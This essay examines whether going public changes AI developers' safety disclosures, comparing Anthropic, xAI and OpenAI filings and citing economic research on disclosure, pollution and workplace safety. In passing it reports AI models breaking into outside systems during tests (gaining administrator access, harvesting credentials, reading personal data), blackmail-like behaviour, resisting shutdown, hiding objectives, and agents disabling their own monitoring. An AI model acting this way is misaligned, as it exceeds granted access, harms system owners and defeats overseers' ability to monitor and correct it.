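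Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when these incidents happened, but Anthropic is now listed. It will have to consider whether an investigation that could lead to a fine of 3% of turnover is material to its shareholders. OpenAI has no such continuing duty while it stays private. An AI law that applies equally to listed and private developers can therefore produce more public information about a listed one.

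The investigations may fail because both companies' incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap for unreleased models, since the safety duties apply only once a developer places a model on the market.

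Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models that a company uses only internally. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI's case is complicated because the break-in involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only model had the broadest confirmed role. If the exemption applies model by model, it might only partly protect OpenAI. If it covers all testing before release, the AI Office will have little power over the models that outsiders know least about.

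## xAI and Anthropic before and after listing

xAI and Anthropic both went from private to listed in 2026. If listing changes what a developer discloses, their documents should look different afterwards. This before-and-after comparison is another way to look for the effect of listing, since comparing listed companies with private ones mixes that effect with every other difference between them.

OpenAI stayed private, so it serves as a comparison. If its disclosures changed in the same way and over the same months as those of xAI and Anthropic, the cause was probably something that affected the whole industry.

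| | xAI, as part of SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 made public | 20 May 2026 | 26 October 2026 | Still confidential |
| First day of trading | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 | None |
| Time listed by 5 December 2026 | 25 weeks | 16 days | None |

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Sixteen days is too short a period to show much about Anthropic. The company launched its latest flagship models, Fable and Mythos 5.2, ten days before its shares began trading, so it has not yet written a system card for a new flagship as a listed company.

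Other things changed in the same months. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act in August. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Public alarm gave every developer, listed or not, a reason to say more about safety. xAI had also changed owners in February.

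OpenAI is also an imperfect check. It sent the SEC a confidential draft S-1 in June, so preparing to list may have changed it in some of the same ways. Altman also gave safety as a reason for postponing the listing, so OpenAI remains unlisted partly because of safety, the subject of the comparison.

Two Chinese developers listed earlier in Hong Kong, Z.ai on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax a day later, so both have been listed for almost 11 months. But they are subject to a different securities regulator and different AI laws, and no one seems to have published a comparison of their safety documents before and after listing.

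### SpaceX's S-1

The most specific passage on AI safety in SpaceX's filing concerns Grok's less restricted modes. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, names a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, and warns that they carry "heightened risks", including explicit images of people who have not consented. MLex (2026) quotes the same warning from the original version of 20 May.

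SpaceX also acknowledges that authorities in the US and abroad are investigating claims that people used its AI to make explicit images of others without their consent, and sexualised images of children. It faces proposed class actions over similar claims, and says it has previously lost access to certain markets because of regulators' sanctions.

SpaceX names two inquiries involving its AI business. In February 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission began examining whether the business had followed EU privacy law in processing people's data, including children's, through Grok. The US Federal Trade Commission has asked the business and other large technology companies how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

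This is more concrete than the AI risk factors in Alphabet's and Microsoft's annual reports, which include no specific events. But investors could have learned most of it elsewhere. Many people had seen Grok's images, and the regulators' inquiries were public. Satter, Wang and Dastin had also found the warning about losing markets a month earlier, in a prospectus that Reuters reviewed in April.

OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that SpaceX disclosed setting aside more than $500 million for potential litigation losses. The OECD's summary, which an AI system wrote, links this money to Grok's images but gives no breakdown, so some of it may relate to other cases. Even so, securities law leads companies to disclose figures like this, which a system card would not include. The figure gives outsiders a rough idea of how expensive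 the company thinks its legal problems could be.

Other parts of the filing are boilerplate. SpaceX writes that it devotes "significant resources to develop, test, and maintain" its AI but may not find every problem before it arises. Alphabet says this in almost the same words in its 10-K. In the passage on regulation, SpaceX lists "AI deception" among many risks, between sycophancy and consumer protection, and does not explain there what it means or whether Grok does it.

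SpaceX also names the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and warns investors that such safety laws could raise its costs or delay new systems. The warning does not cover the dangers the laws are meant to prevent.

Four days after trading began, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group that advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC. It wrote that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March and that SpaceX had not disclosed this in its amended S-1 of 3 June. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), the group also cited a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SpaceX had mentioned only "changes in personnel" and other reorganisation in general terms.

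SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already cautioned investors against buying them, so it was not neutral. Its complaint was financial, since it wanted to know whether the departures had reduced the value of xAI's assets. Still, the departure of most of a developer's founders matters when judging its safety practices, because new managers may not keep their predecessors' promises.

### xAI's documents since June

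The model cards that xAI published before and after the listing show no consistent change.

| | While private | While listed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Grok 4 card came six weeks after release | Grok 4.5 reportedly went on sale without a card |
| Stated purpose | Grok 4.20 card assesses the model's "safety profile" | Grok 4.5 card mainly details capabilities |
| Version tested | Grok 4.20 tested in single-agent mode unless stated | Grok 4.6 tested in its final version unless stated |

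Late publication seems to have continued. The Grok 4.5 card emphasizes safety less than the Grok 4.20 card did, while the Grok 4.6 card describes a good practice. With so few cards, these differences could easily come from who wrote each one.

xAI's Risk Management Framework dates from August 2025, ten months before the listing. It can serve as a baseline for later versions.

xAI's overall grade in the AI Safety Index fell from D to F, but the evidence predates its listing and so does not show how it has behaved as a listed company. Preparing for the offering could still have contributed to the lower grade. xAI did not return the index's survey that spring, and lawyers often advise a company that is about to sell shares to say as little as possible. However, Anthropic and OpenAI returned the survey, and they sent their own draft filings to the SEC around the beginning of June.

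The clearest addition since June is regular financial reports, which xAI did not have to publish as an independent private company. The latest is SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 30 September. Investors can now see how much SpaceX spends on AI each quarter, but the SEC's form has no item for safety test results, so they can read the reports without learning whether Grok has become more dangerous.

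Outside shareholders have little power to demand more. In mid-October SpaceX's ten-vote shares, most of which Musk holds, carried about 87% of the votes.

### Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its S-1 publicly. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Axios counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

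The length of a risk-factor section is, on its own, weak evidence of openness. Finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a great many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Axios counted 50,400 words of risk factors in the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company not widely seen as a danger to humanity.

The risk section seems to have grown during the SEC's review. Reuters had seen an early version by late September, and TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) put its risk section at 80 pages. Anthropic may have added material because of new incidents, because SEC staff asked for it, or because its lawyers continued drafting. The SEC usually publishes its letters to a company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at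 the earliest. The letters could show whether the SEC asked about safety at all.

Many of the warnings that attracted attention covered matters that Anthropic or others had already made public.

| Statement in the S-1 | What was already public |
|---|---|
| Four models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic had been reporting on these incidents since July |
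| AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down | Anthropic described blackmail in tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 |
| Its most capable models could give meaningful help to people developing chemical or biological weapons | Its system cards covered the subject in far more detail |
| Models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment may decline | METR had doubted six days earlier that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
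| The insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Apparently not a subject of its safety documents |

In one of the break-ins, according to Anthropic, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors, as it had told the public, that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

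The S-1 also connects risks that Anthropic's safety documents tend to treat separately. Anthropic explains that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. Misaligned models could therefore undermine the work meant to keep them safe, or introduce flaws into the training of later models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An engineer could have pieced this together from several system cards, but investors can now read it in a single document, for whose accuracy Anthropic is legally liable.

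Other new information concerned the business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed ten points for readers who already knew the company well. One was that Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to build better models, known as recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Many safety researchers consider recursive self-improvement especially dangerous, and more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing to demand a ban on it. The disclosure that Anthropic's commercial success depends on it is therefore important safety information, even though it includes no test results.

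Mowshowitz also raised the question of who will control Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The share has no economic value, so the founders' voting majority does not depend on how much Anthropic stock they own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

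As at SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, outside shareholders at Anthropic cannot force the company to disclose more. They also cannot force it to spend less on safety. Anthropic is a poor test of whether shareholder pressure changes a developer's behaviour, because its founders arranged to resist that pressure before the company sold its first share.

### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thought the S-1 played down the danger "quite a lot". He objected that Anthropic mentioned existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

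The wording supports him. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers did not use appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, which is more than 60 words long. Anthropic never says in it whether it shares the concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much more direct and has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. An investor might reasonably want to know that the chief executive holds this view.

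Mills read the same document as "an unusually candid warning". The candour may have a legal explanation. Leaving a serious problem out of an S-1 exposes a company to lawsuits, so it has good reason to disclose every one it knows about. Anthropic conceded, for example, that people had already got around its safeguards and might do so again.

These two readings are about different parts of the filing. Anthropic is direct about past events, such as the break-ins and the failures of its safeguards, where a vague warning could bring a lawsuit like the one that cost Alphabet $350 million. It is vaguer about extinction. A cautious company has little to fear legally from understating a risk of that kind if it mentions the risk somewhere, because no shareholders would survive to sue.

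Liability can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX faced the same law and wrote mainly about lawsuits, regulators and offensive content when it discussed Grok. Part of the reason for the difference is that AI is Anthropic's entire business, so almost anything that goes wrong with its models could be material. Anthropic had also been publishing information about the dangers of its models for years. If it had described them as safe in the S-1, shareholders' lawyers could have quoted its own system cards against it. A developer that has published little about such dangers has fewer past statements to contradict.

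### Since Anthropic's listing

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would use the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and the model better aligned. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

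The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants an industry-wide rule requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

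This is in tension with what Anthropic had told investors a month earlier. Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would otherwise wait for the rest of the industry before slowing down. The delay goes a little further than that. Amodei also called for limits on recursive self-improvement, which the company's business plan depends on. The two positions are compatible if the limits also bind Anthropic's rivals, since Anthropic would then lose time but not its position relative to them.

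Amodei announced the delay before the market opened, in an essay of more than 4,000 words on his personal website. Securities law does not necessarily require anything more formal. Form 8-K has no specific item for a delayed training run, although a company can report one voluntarily. Regulation FD, which bars a listed company from telling favoured investors first, allows announcements on websites and social media if investors know to look there. The SEC accepted this in 2013, after the chief executive of Netflix published viewing figures on his Facebook page.

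Amodei's blog post was easier for the public to read than a securities filing and gave him room to explain his reasons, but it also argued for new laws, which mixed disclosure with advocacy. Readers learned how long the delay would last and what it was for. As reported, the test for ending the delay is whether Anthropic is satisfied, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in January whether the company has met its own standard.

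Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when trading began that morning. This counts against the theory that shareholders punish a developer for putting safety first, but it is only one morning. Some investors may have been buying because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. Others may have thought it was worth losing six weeks to avoid an expensive accident.

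The announcement also resembles what Anthropic did before it listed. In September, Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development and promised independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Anthropic published its risk report and both main incident reports while preparing its offering. It remained open about safety throughout the listing process, and nothing it published in its first 16 days of trading clearly breaks with its past.

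### OpenAI's decision to stay private

Altman told *Fortune* in September that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment" to list. Berkowitz and Phifer reported that he said OpenAI had work to do on safety, alignment and cooperation with governments, and that he was happy to do it "as a private company". He also argued that OpenAI must be free to make decisions that do not clearly benefit its business or shareholders, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

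Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason to delay its listing. In June, before most of the summer's incidents became public, the *New York Times* reported that the company was leaning towards a listing in 2027. OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. It hoped for a valuation of about $1 trillion, but SpaceX's shares had jumped after its offering and then fallen sharply, and the war with Iran had unsettled markets.

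Altman's argument has also become less persuasive. Within two weeks of listing, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model, and its share price rose. OpenAI could presumably arrange its voting rights to protect such decisions too, since a nonprofit foundation already controls it. But Altman may be thinking of harder choices than this delay. No listed developer has yet given up a large part of its revenue for safety, so it is too early to know how shareholders would respond.

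OpenAI published a lot about safety while it was delaying its listing. It disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, issued system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, and released guidelines for investigating incidents. In September it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By late October, according to ABC News, it had also said that some of its AI agents had disabled their own monitoring.

OpenAI and Anthropic thus became more open about incidents at about the same time, although one was preparing to list and the other had backed away from listing. The summer's break-ins, new laws and public alarm explain this better than listing does. xAI went through the same summer and did list, but its documents changed much less.

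The listings did give the public more information about ownership and money. Anyone can now look up who controls Anthropic's votes and how much SpaceX has reserved for lawsuits. OpenAI's draft S-1 may contain equally frank warnings, but it remains confidential. If OpenAI revives its listing, it will have to publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

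## What research on other industries finds about listing and disclosure

Two listings in one year are too few to show how a stock market listing changes an AI developer. In other industries, economists have compared thousands of listed and private companies using financial, pollution and workplace injury records. Their theories and results give some idea of what to expect from AI developers.

### Two theories of silence

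In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies will disclose even bad news if investors assume the worst about those that stay silent. Suppose five companies have each tested a product, and the results make their shares worth $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. Each company can prove its result or say nothing, but it can't lie. Investors know the five values but not which company has which.

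Suppose five companies are worth $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and investors can't tell which is which. If all five stay silent, investors will pay the average, $6, for any of them. The companies worth $10 and $8 do better by publishing. Investors then know that the silent companies are worth $6, $4 and $2, so they pay only $4. The $6 company now publishes, the average for the last two falls to $3, and the $4 company publishes as well. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only the $2 company silent. That company gains nothing by publishing, because investors can already infer its value.

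Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly, for example because rivals learn from it. Suppose publishing costs each company $3.50 a share in lost advantage. The $10 company still publishes, because it would then be worth $6.50, more than the $6 investors would pay if it kept quiet. Investors then pay $5 for each of the others. The $8 company would be worth only $4.50 after publishing, so it and the other three keep quiet, and investors can't tell which of them have fairly good results and which have terrible ones.

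Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that unravelling can also fail when investors don't know whether a company has a result to publish. This problem is common in AI, because a developer that publishes no test results for a dangerous ability may never have tested for it.

Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning implies that a company should disclose more once it lists, because many outside investors then factor its silence into its share price every day. Verrecchia's argument suggests that it will still withhold anything its rivals could use. It may even tell its investors less than before, because a private company can brief a few large shareholders in confidence, while a listed one generally can't tell its shareholders anything material without also telling its competitors.

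Both theories are about facts that affect a company's value. If a product could hurt strangers at little cost to its maker, investors have no strong reason to value the company less for not disclosing that risk.

### Pollution and injuries

Studies of listing measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how much companies disclose about their finances, how much they disclose about harm to other people, and how much harm they do.

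In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) matched American companies' accounts to the greenhouse gas emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency recorded at their sites from 2007 to 2016. After adjusting for size, debt, industry and state, they found that independent private companies emitted about 33% less than listed ones. Among the largest emitters, the gap was about 72%. Companies owned by private-equity firms had emissions similar to those of listed ones.

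The adjustments matter a lot, because in the raw data the independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue. The most common type of private energy company was a customer-owned cooperative, which has little in common with OpenAI. Private companies that had to disclose information in 10-Ks emitted more than twice as much as those that didn't, probably because the filers included some of the biggest energy producers.

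Private-equity owners may reduce pollution when doing so saves them money. Wu and Bai found in *Private Equity and Gas Emissions* that American power plants emitted 4.2% less carbon dioxide per unit of output after buyouts, mainly because they used fuel more efficiently. AI developers don't save money in this way when they test whether a model can help people make bioweapons.

The findings on workplace safety conflict. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) studied 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed between private and listed owners. When a mine came under a listed owner, safety violations linked to unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57%, and coal output per hour of mining rose by 13.2%. Violations linked to the most likely accidents did not rise similarly. Both increases occurred only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders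 then find it hard to tell bad luck from bad management, so managers feel pressure to raise output by taking risks that shareholders will probably never notice.

This result is worrying for AI because the most serious dangers are also unlikely in any one year. A manager who skips a precaution against a one-in-a-thousand accident will usually face no consequences.

Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. They attribute the difference to journalists and regulators, who paid more attention to safety at listed companies. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. In Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours*, Liang said that reporters and regulators have limited time, so they concentrate on the most visible companies.

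Scrutiny might prevent the everyday injuries that inspectors and journalists notice without stopping managers from risking rarer accidents. That would reconcile Liang's results with the coal study, but not with another paper's findings. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injury rates fell by 11.1% to 15.0% after private-equity firms bought listed American companies, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely, which a listed company could also do. But injury rates fell more after these buyouts than after buyouts of companies that were already private, so leaving the stock market may itself have helped.

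### Financial reporting

The evidence on company accounts is more consistent. Private companies in Britain have to file accounts under much the same rules as listed ones. In 2005, Ray Ball and Lakshmanan Shivakumar found that these private companies were slower than listed ones to record losses when business went badly. In 2006, David Burgstahler, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz found that private companies in 13 European countries did more than listed ones to manage their reported profits, for example by smoothing out good and bad years, though strong legal systems reduced this in both groups.

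A likely reason is that the owners and lenders of a private company can ask its managers for information directly, while the shareholders of a listed company depend on its accounts. American evidence is more mixed, since private companies with publicly traded bonds seem to report more reliable profits than listed companies, whose managers have to consider the share price.

### Disclosure of harm

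*Venture Capital Backing and ESG Disclosure in Private Firms* (2026) counted words about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters on the homepages of nearly 37,000 American companies from 2013 to 2023. Companies without venture capital used about 39% more of this language in the year before they listed. Companies with venture capital showed no such jump; they had added this language gradually over earlier funding rounds.

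OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all raised venture capital, so this study gives no reason to expect them to suddenly become more open just before a listing. Homepage text about responsibility is also a weak measure of candour, because a company can write a lot of it without admitting any harm.

In *Corporate Omissions*, Crippa, Berg and Rigobon (2026) studied about 8,300 listed American companies a year. The share that disclosed their direct emissions rose from roughly 4% in 2012 to 17% in 2023. Higher emitters were less likely to disclose than otherwise similar companies, and correcting for this raised the estimate of average emissions by 15% to 19%. The correction depends on a statistical model, because nobody can observe the missing figures, but Crippa and colleagues checked it against companies that later began to disclose.

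Being listed clearly did not cause unravelling here. Shive and Forster found that heavier emitters did use the phrase "greenhouse gas" more often in their 10-Ks, mostly when discussing regulation that might affect them. Together, the two studies suggest that heavy polluters warn investors about climate rules more readily than they publish their own emissions figures. The AI risk factors in Alphabet's and Microsoft's annual reports look similar, with many warnings and no test results.

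A specific legal duty to disclose can achieve more. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records. They also had to file an 8-K within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger. The mine regulator already published all of this information on its website.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their SEC filings with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. After the requirement took effect, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. An 8-K filing about an imminent danger at a mine lowered the owner's share price by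 an average of 0.41%, and mutual funds sold some of their shares in the company.

Where information appears can therefore matter even when it is already public. If the same holds for AI, requiring listed developers to include test results from their system cards in securities filings could change how they behave. But mine inspectors issue citations under common rules, and AI has no similar standard measure of danger. A developer that could choose its own tests could more easily make its safety record look good.

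Evidence from Brazil also supports specific disclosure duties. In *ESG and financial performance in public and private companies*, Dorfleitner, Eckberg and Spitzeck used the same questionnaire to score 156 listed and 317 private companies from 2017 to 2023. The listed companies scored lower, mainly on governance. After Brazil required listed companies to disclose ESG information, their scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to those of private companies. Some of that rise may reflect better paperwork, since companies score higher when they formally document their practices.

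### Companies that list are different beforehand

Companies choose whether and when to list, which makes it hard to tell what listing causes. A company that lists just after a breakthrough, for example, would probably look worse over the next few years even if it had stayed private, but listing would seem to have caused the decline in a simple before-and-after comparison. Listing could also seem to make companies more open if companies that are already more open are more willing to list.

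Shive and Forster compared companies of similar size in the same industry, but researchers can't match companies on traits they don't observe, such as a founder's attitude to secrecy. Shive and Forster also looked at 21 companies that switched between private and listed status. These too generally emitted less while private, but Shive and Forster interpreted this cautiously because a company that changes status usually changes in many other ways at the same time.

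In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) used a better comparison group: companies that had filed to list and then withdrew. They had also wanted to list, so they were at a similar stage to the companies that went ahead. But companies may withdraw because they are in trouble, which would bias the comparison again. To address this, Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each company filed.

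Two similar technology companies might file to go public in the same year, and one might withdraw because the market falls over the next two months, while the other lists because the market holds up after it files. A two-month market movement has little to do with the quality of either company's research, so which one lists is close to random. Bernstein checked this by looking at market movements at other times, when they could no longer affect the decision to list, and found that they did not predict later innovation.

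A study described by Stanford GSB (2013) covered thousands of technology companies that listed or withdrew plans to list between 1985 and 2003, and used patents to measure their innovation over the following five years. Listing reduced the novelty of companies' own inventions by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited theirs, but did not change the number of patents. Important inventors were also more likely to leave newly listed companies, which bought more technology from others.

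Bernstein's result is good evidence that listing can change what a company does, but he did not measure disclosure or safety.

| Study | Comparison | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shive and Forster | Private and listed companies with similar characteristics | Differences that the data don't record |
| Cohn and colleagues | Workplaces before and after a buyout, against similar workplaces | The buyout brings new owners as well as a delisting |
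| Gilje and Wittry | The same mine under private and listed owners | Listed buyers may pick mines they plan to work harder |
| Bernstein | Companies that completed or withdrew a listing | Market falls might affect innovation in some other way |

OpenAI's postponed listing can't serve as the withdrawn offering in a study like Bernstein's, because safety was one of the reasons for the delay.

### Would the same effects appear at the six developers?

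The findings on financial reporting are the most likely to apply to AI developers, because listed companies of any size have the same basic reporting duties. These findings have little bearing on safety tests, which those duties don't specifically cover.

Liang and colleagues attribute listed companies' better safety records to greater scrutiny. Listing could make an ordinary private factory much more visible, since it may otherwise never appear in a national newspaper. It would probably add less scrutiny for frontier AI developers, because journalists, regulators and researchers already watched OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI closely when all three were private.

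Theories about scattered shareholders also fit these companies badly. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that listed companies drift away from socially responsible choices because each of their many shareholders feels little responsibility for the outcome. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders hold a majority of the votes, and at Anthropic the co-founders share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so someone is still clearly responsible after listing. Whether that makes a company safer depends on what those in control want.

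*Firm Ownership and Pollution* suggests that shareholders' support for preventing pollution also depends on how much of the company they own. In its model, small shareholders want the company to spend more on prevention than large ones do, because they get the same clean air but give up less profit for it. By that logic, founders who control the votes but own a small share of the profits should favour more caution than founders who own half the company. Special voting shares, which investors often dislike, could then be good for safety. However, the model leaves out ambition, and a founder determined to build the most powerful AI first might accept risks that ordinary shareholders would not.

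A more practical obstacle is the lack of comparable data. Economists could study pollution and injuries at private companies because regulators collected records from them as well as from listed ones. Nobody publishes a similar record of dangerous AI incidents for each developer, so researchers can count what the six developers disclose but can't yet check it against an independent measure of harm.

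## Whether listing status predicts disclosure among AI developers

Researchers have scored AI developers' disclosures often enough to allow a comparison between listed and private companies. The FMTI, the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings also cover companies outside the main six, such as IBM and Alibaba, which makes both groups larger.

In a fourth set of scores, which includes Microsoft, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) rated 16 companies on promises about safety, security and public trust, nearly all made in 2023. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only if there was public evidence from the company itself by the end of 2024. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence of it earned no point, so the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct.

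### Averages by status

The table classes each company by its status when the researchers gathered their evidence.

| Scores | Listed companies | Their average | Private companies | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2024 | 10 | 52% | 6 | 53% |
| SaferAI, 2025 | 6 | 17% | 6 | 21% |
| FMTI, 2025 | 5 | 46.4 | 8 | 37.1 |
| AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | 3 | 1.39 | 5 | 1.66 |
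| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | 4 | 1.27 | 5 | 1.28 |

(The company scores that Wang and colleagues print average 52.5%, not the 53.3% they report, so one of them is probably a misprint. Correcting it would move either group's average by only about two points.)

Listed companies are clearly ahead only in the FMTI, and that lead depends on IBM. The five listed companies scored 95 (IBM), 41 (Google), 39 (Amazon), 31 (Meta) and 26 (Alibaba). Without IBM they average 34.3, which is below the private companies' 37.1. A fairer comparison also drops the best private company, Writer, and listed companies then lead by 34.3 to 32.1. The private companies' lead in SaferAI's ratings also depends on a few companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The other four private companies average only 15%.

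The tie in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index depends on whether Z.ai, a Chinese developer formally named Knowledge Atlas Technology, is classed as listed or private. It listed between the index's two editions, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026), and was still listed around the time the Future of Life Institute stopped gathering evidence in June. The company's announcement from that month, *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board*, gives its Hong Kong stock code and proposes a further listing in mainland China.

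The gap between listed and private companies is weak evidence because reclassifying one company can change which group is ahead. If Z.ai had still been private, listed companies would have led by 1.40 to 1.21. xAI was still private, although SpaceX had already published its S-1. Counting xAI as listed would put private companies ahead by 1.44 to 1.15.

The index's information-sharing grades give a similar picture. Converted to numbers, they average about 1.5 for listed companies and 1.7 for private ones.

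Z.ai's score fell from 1.12 to 0.88 after it listed, but other Chinese developers' scores also fell. DeepSeek, which stayed private, fell from 1.02 to 0.47, and Alibaba Cloud, whose parent was listed throughout, fell from 0.98 to 0.87.

Wan and colleagues reported average scores of 46.4 for "established" companies and 35.6 for start-ups, and noted that only the established ones were publicly traded. But they classed xAI as established, and with it in that group the published scores average 41.0 for established companies and 40.4 for start-ups, which leaves almost no gap. The figure of 46.4 fits the five companies that were actually listed. Wan and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the difference they reported, and they discussed it as a difference between types of company, not between listed and private companies.

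### Could the gap be chance?

A permutation test compares the score gap between listed and privately held companies with the gaps produced by every other way of grouping them. If listing had nothing to do with the scores, the actual gap should be typical of the others.

The FMTI and the AI Safety Index both cover two frontier developers that were listed at the time (Google and Meta) and three that were private (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI). There are ten ways to pick two companies out of five.

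| Pair | FMTI average | AI Safety Index average, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | 43.5 | 2.34 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 40.5 | 2.47 |
| Anthropic and Meta | 38.5 | 1.99 |
| Google and OpenAI | 38.0 | 2.15 |
| Google and Meta (the listed pair) | 36.0 | 1.67 |
| OpenAI and Meta | 33.0 | 1.80 |
| Anthropic and xAI | 30.0 | 1.66 |
| Google and xAI | 27.5 | 1.33 |
| OpenAI and xAI | 24.5 | 1.47 |
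| Meta and xAI | 22.5 | 0.99 |

In the FMTI, the two listed companies, Google and Meta, average 36.0, and the three private companies average 31.7. Of the ten possible pairs of these five companies, five average at least as high as Google and Meta, counting Google and Meta themselves. In the AI Safety Index, the private companies lead by 1.86 to 1.67, and five of the ten pairs average as low as Google and Meta or lower. In each index, a pair chosen at random would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about half the time, and the two gaps are in opposite directions.

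The test could not have given strong evidence of an effect. Even if Google and Meta had taken the top two places, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 10, and researchers usually look for a probability below 1 in 20.

An ordinary result doesn't show that listing has no effect, either. Suppose listing had added 25 points to the FMTI scores of Google and Meta. Without it, they would have scored 16 and 6, against 46, 35 and 14 for the private companies. Even that would not be the most lopsided result possible, because Google would still be ahead of xAI. Five companies are therefore too few to rule out an effect of 25 points, which is more than half of Anthropic's total score.

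Using all 13 companies in the FMTI allows a better test. Five companies chosen at random from the 13 would average at least 46.4, the listed group's average, 26% of the time (340 of 1,287 possible groups). However, this test is weakened by mixing frontier developers with much smaller companies that have different reasons to disclose.

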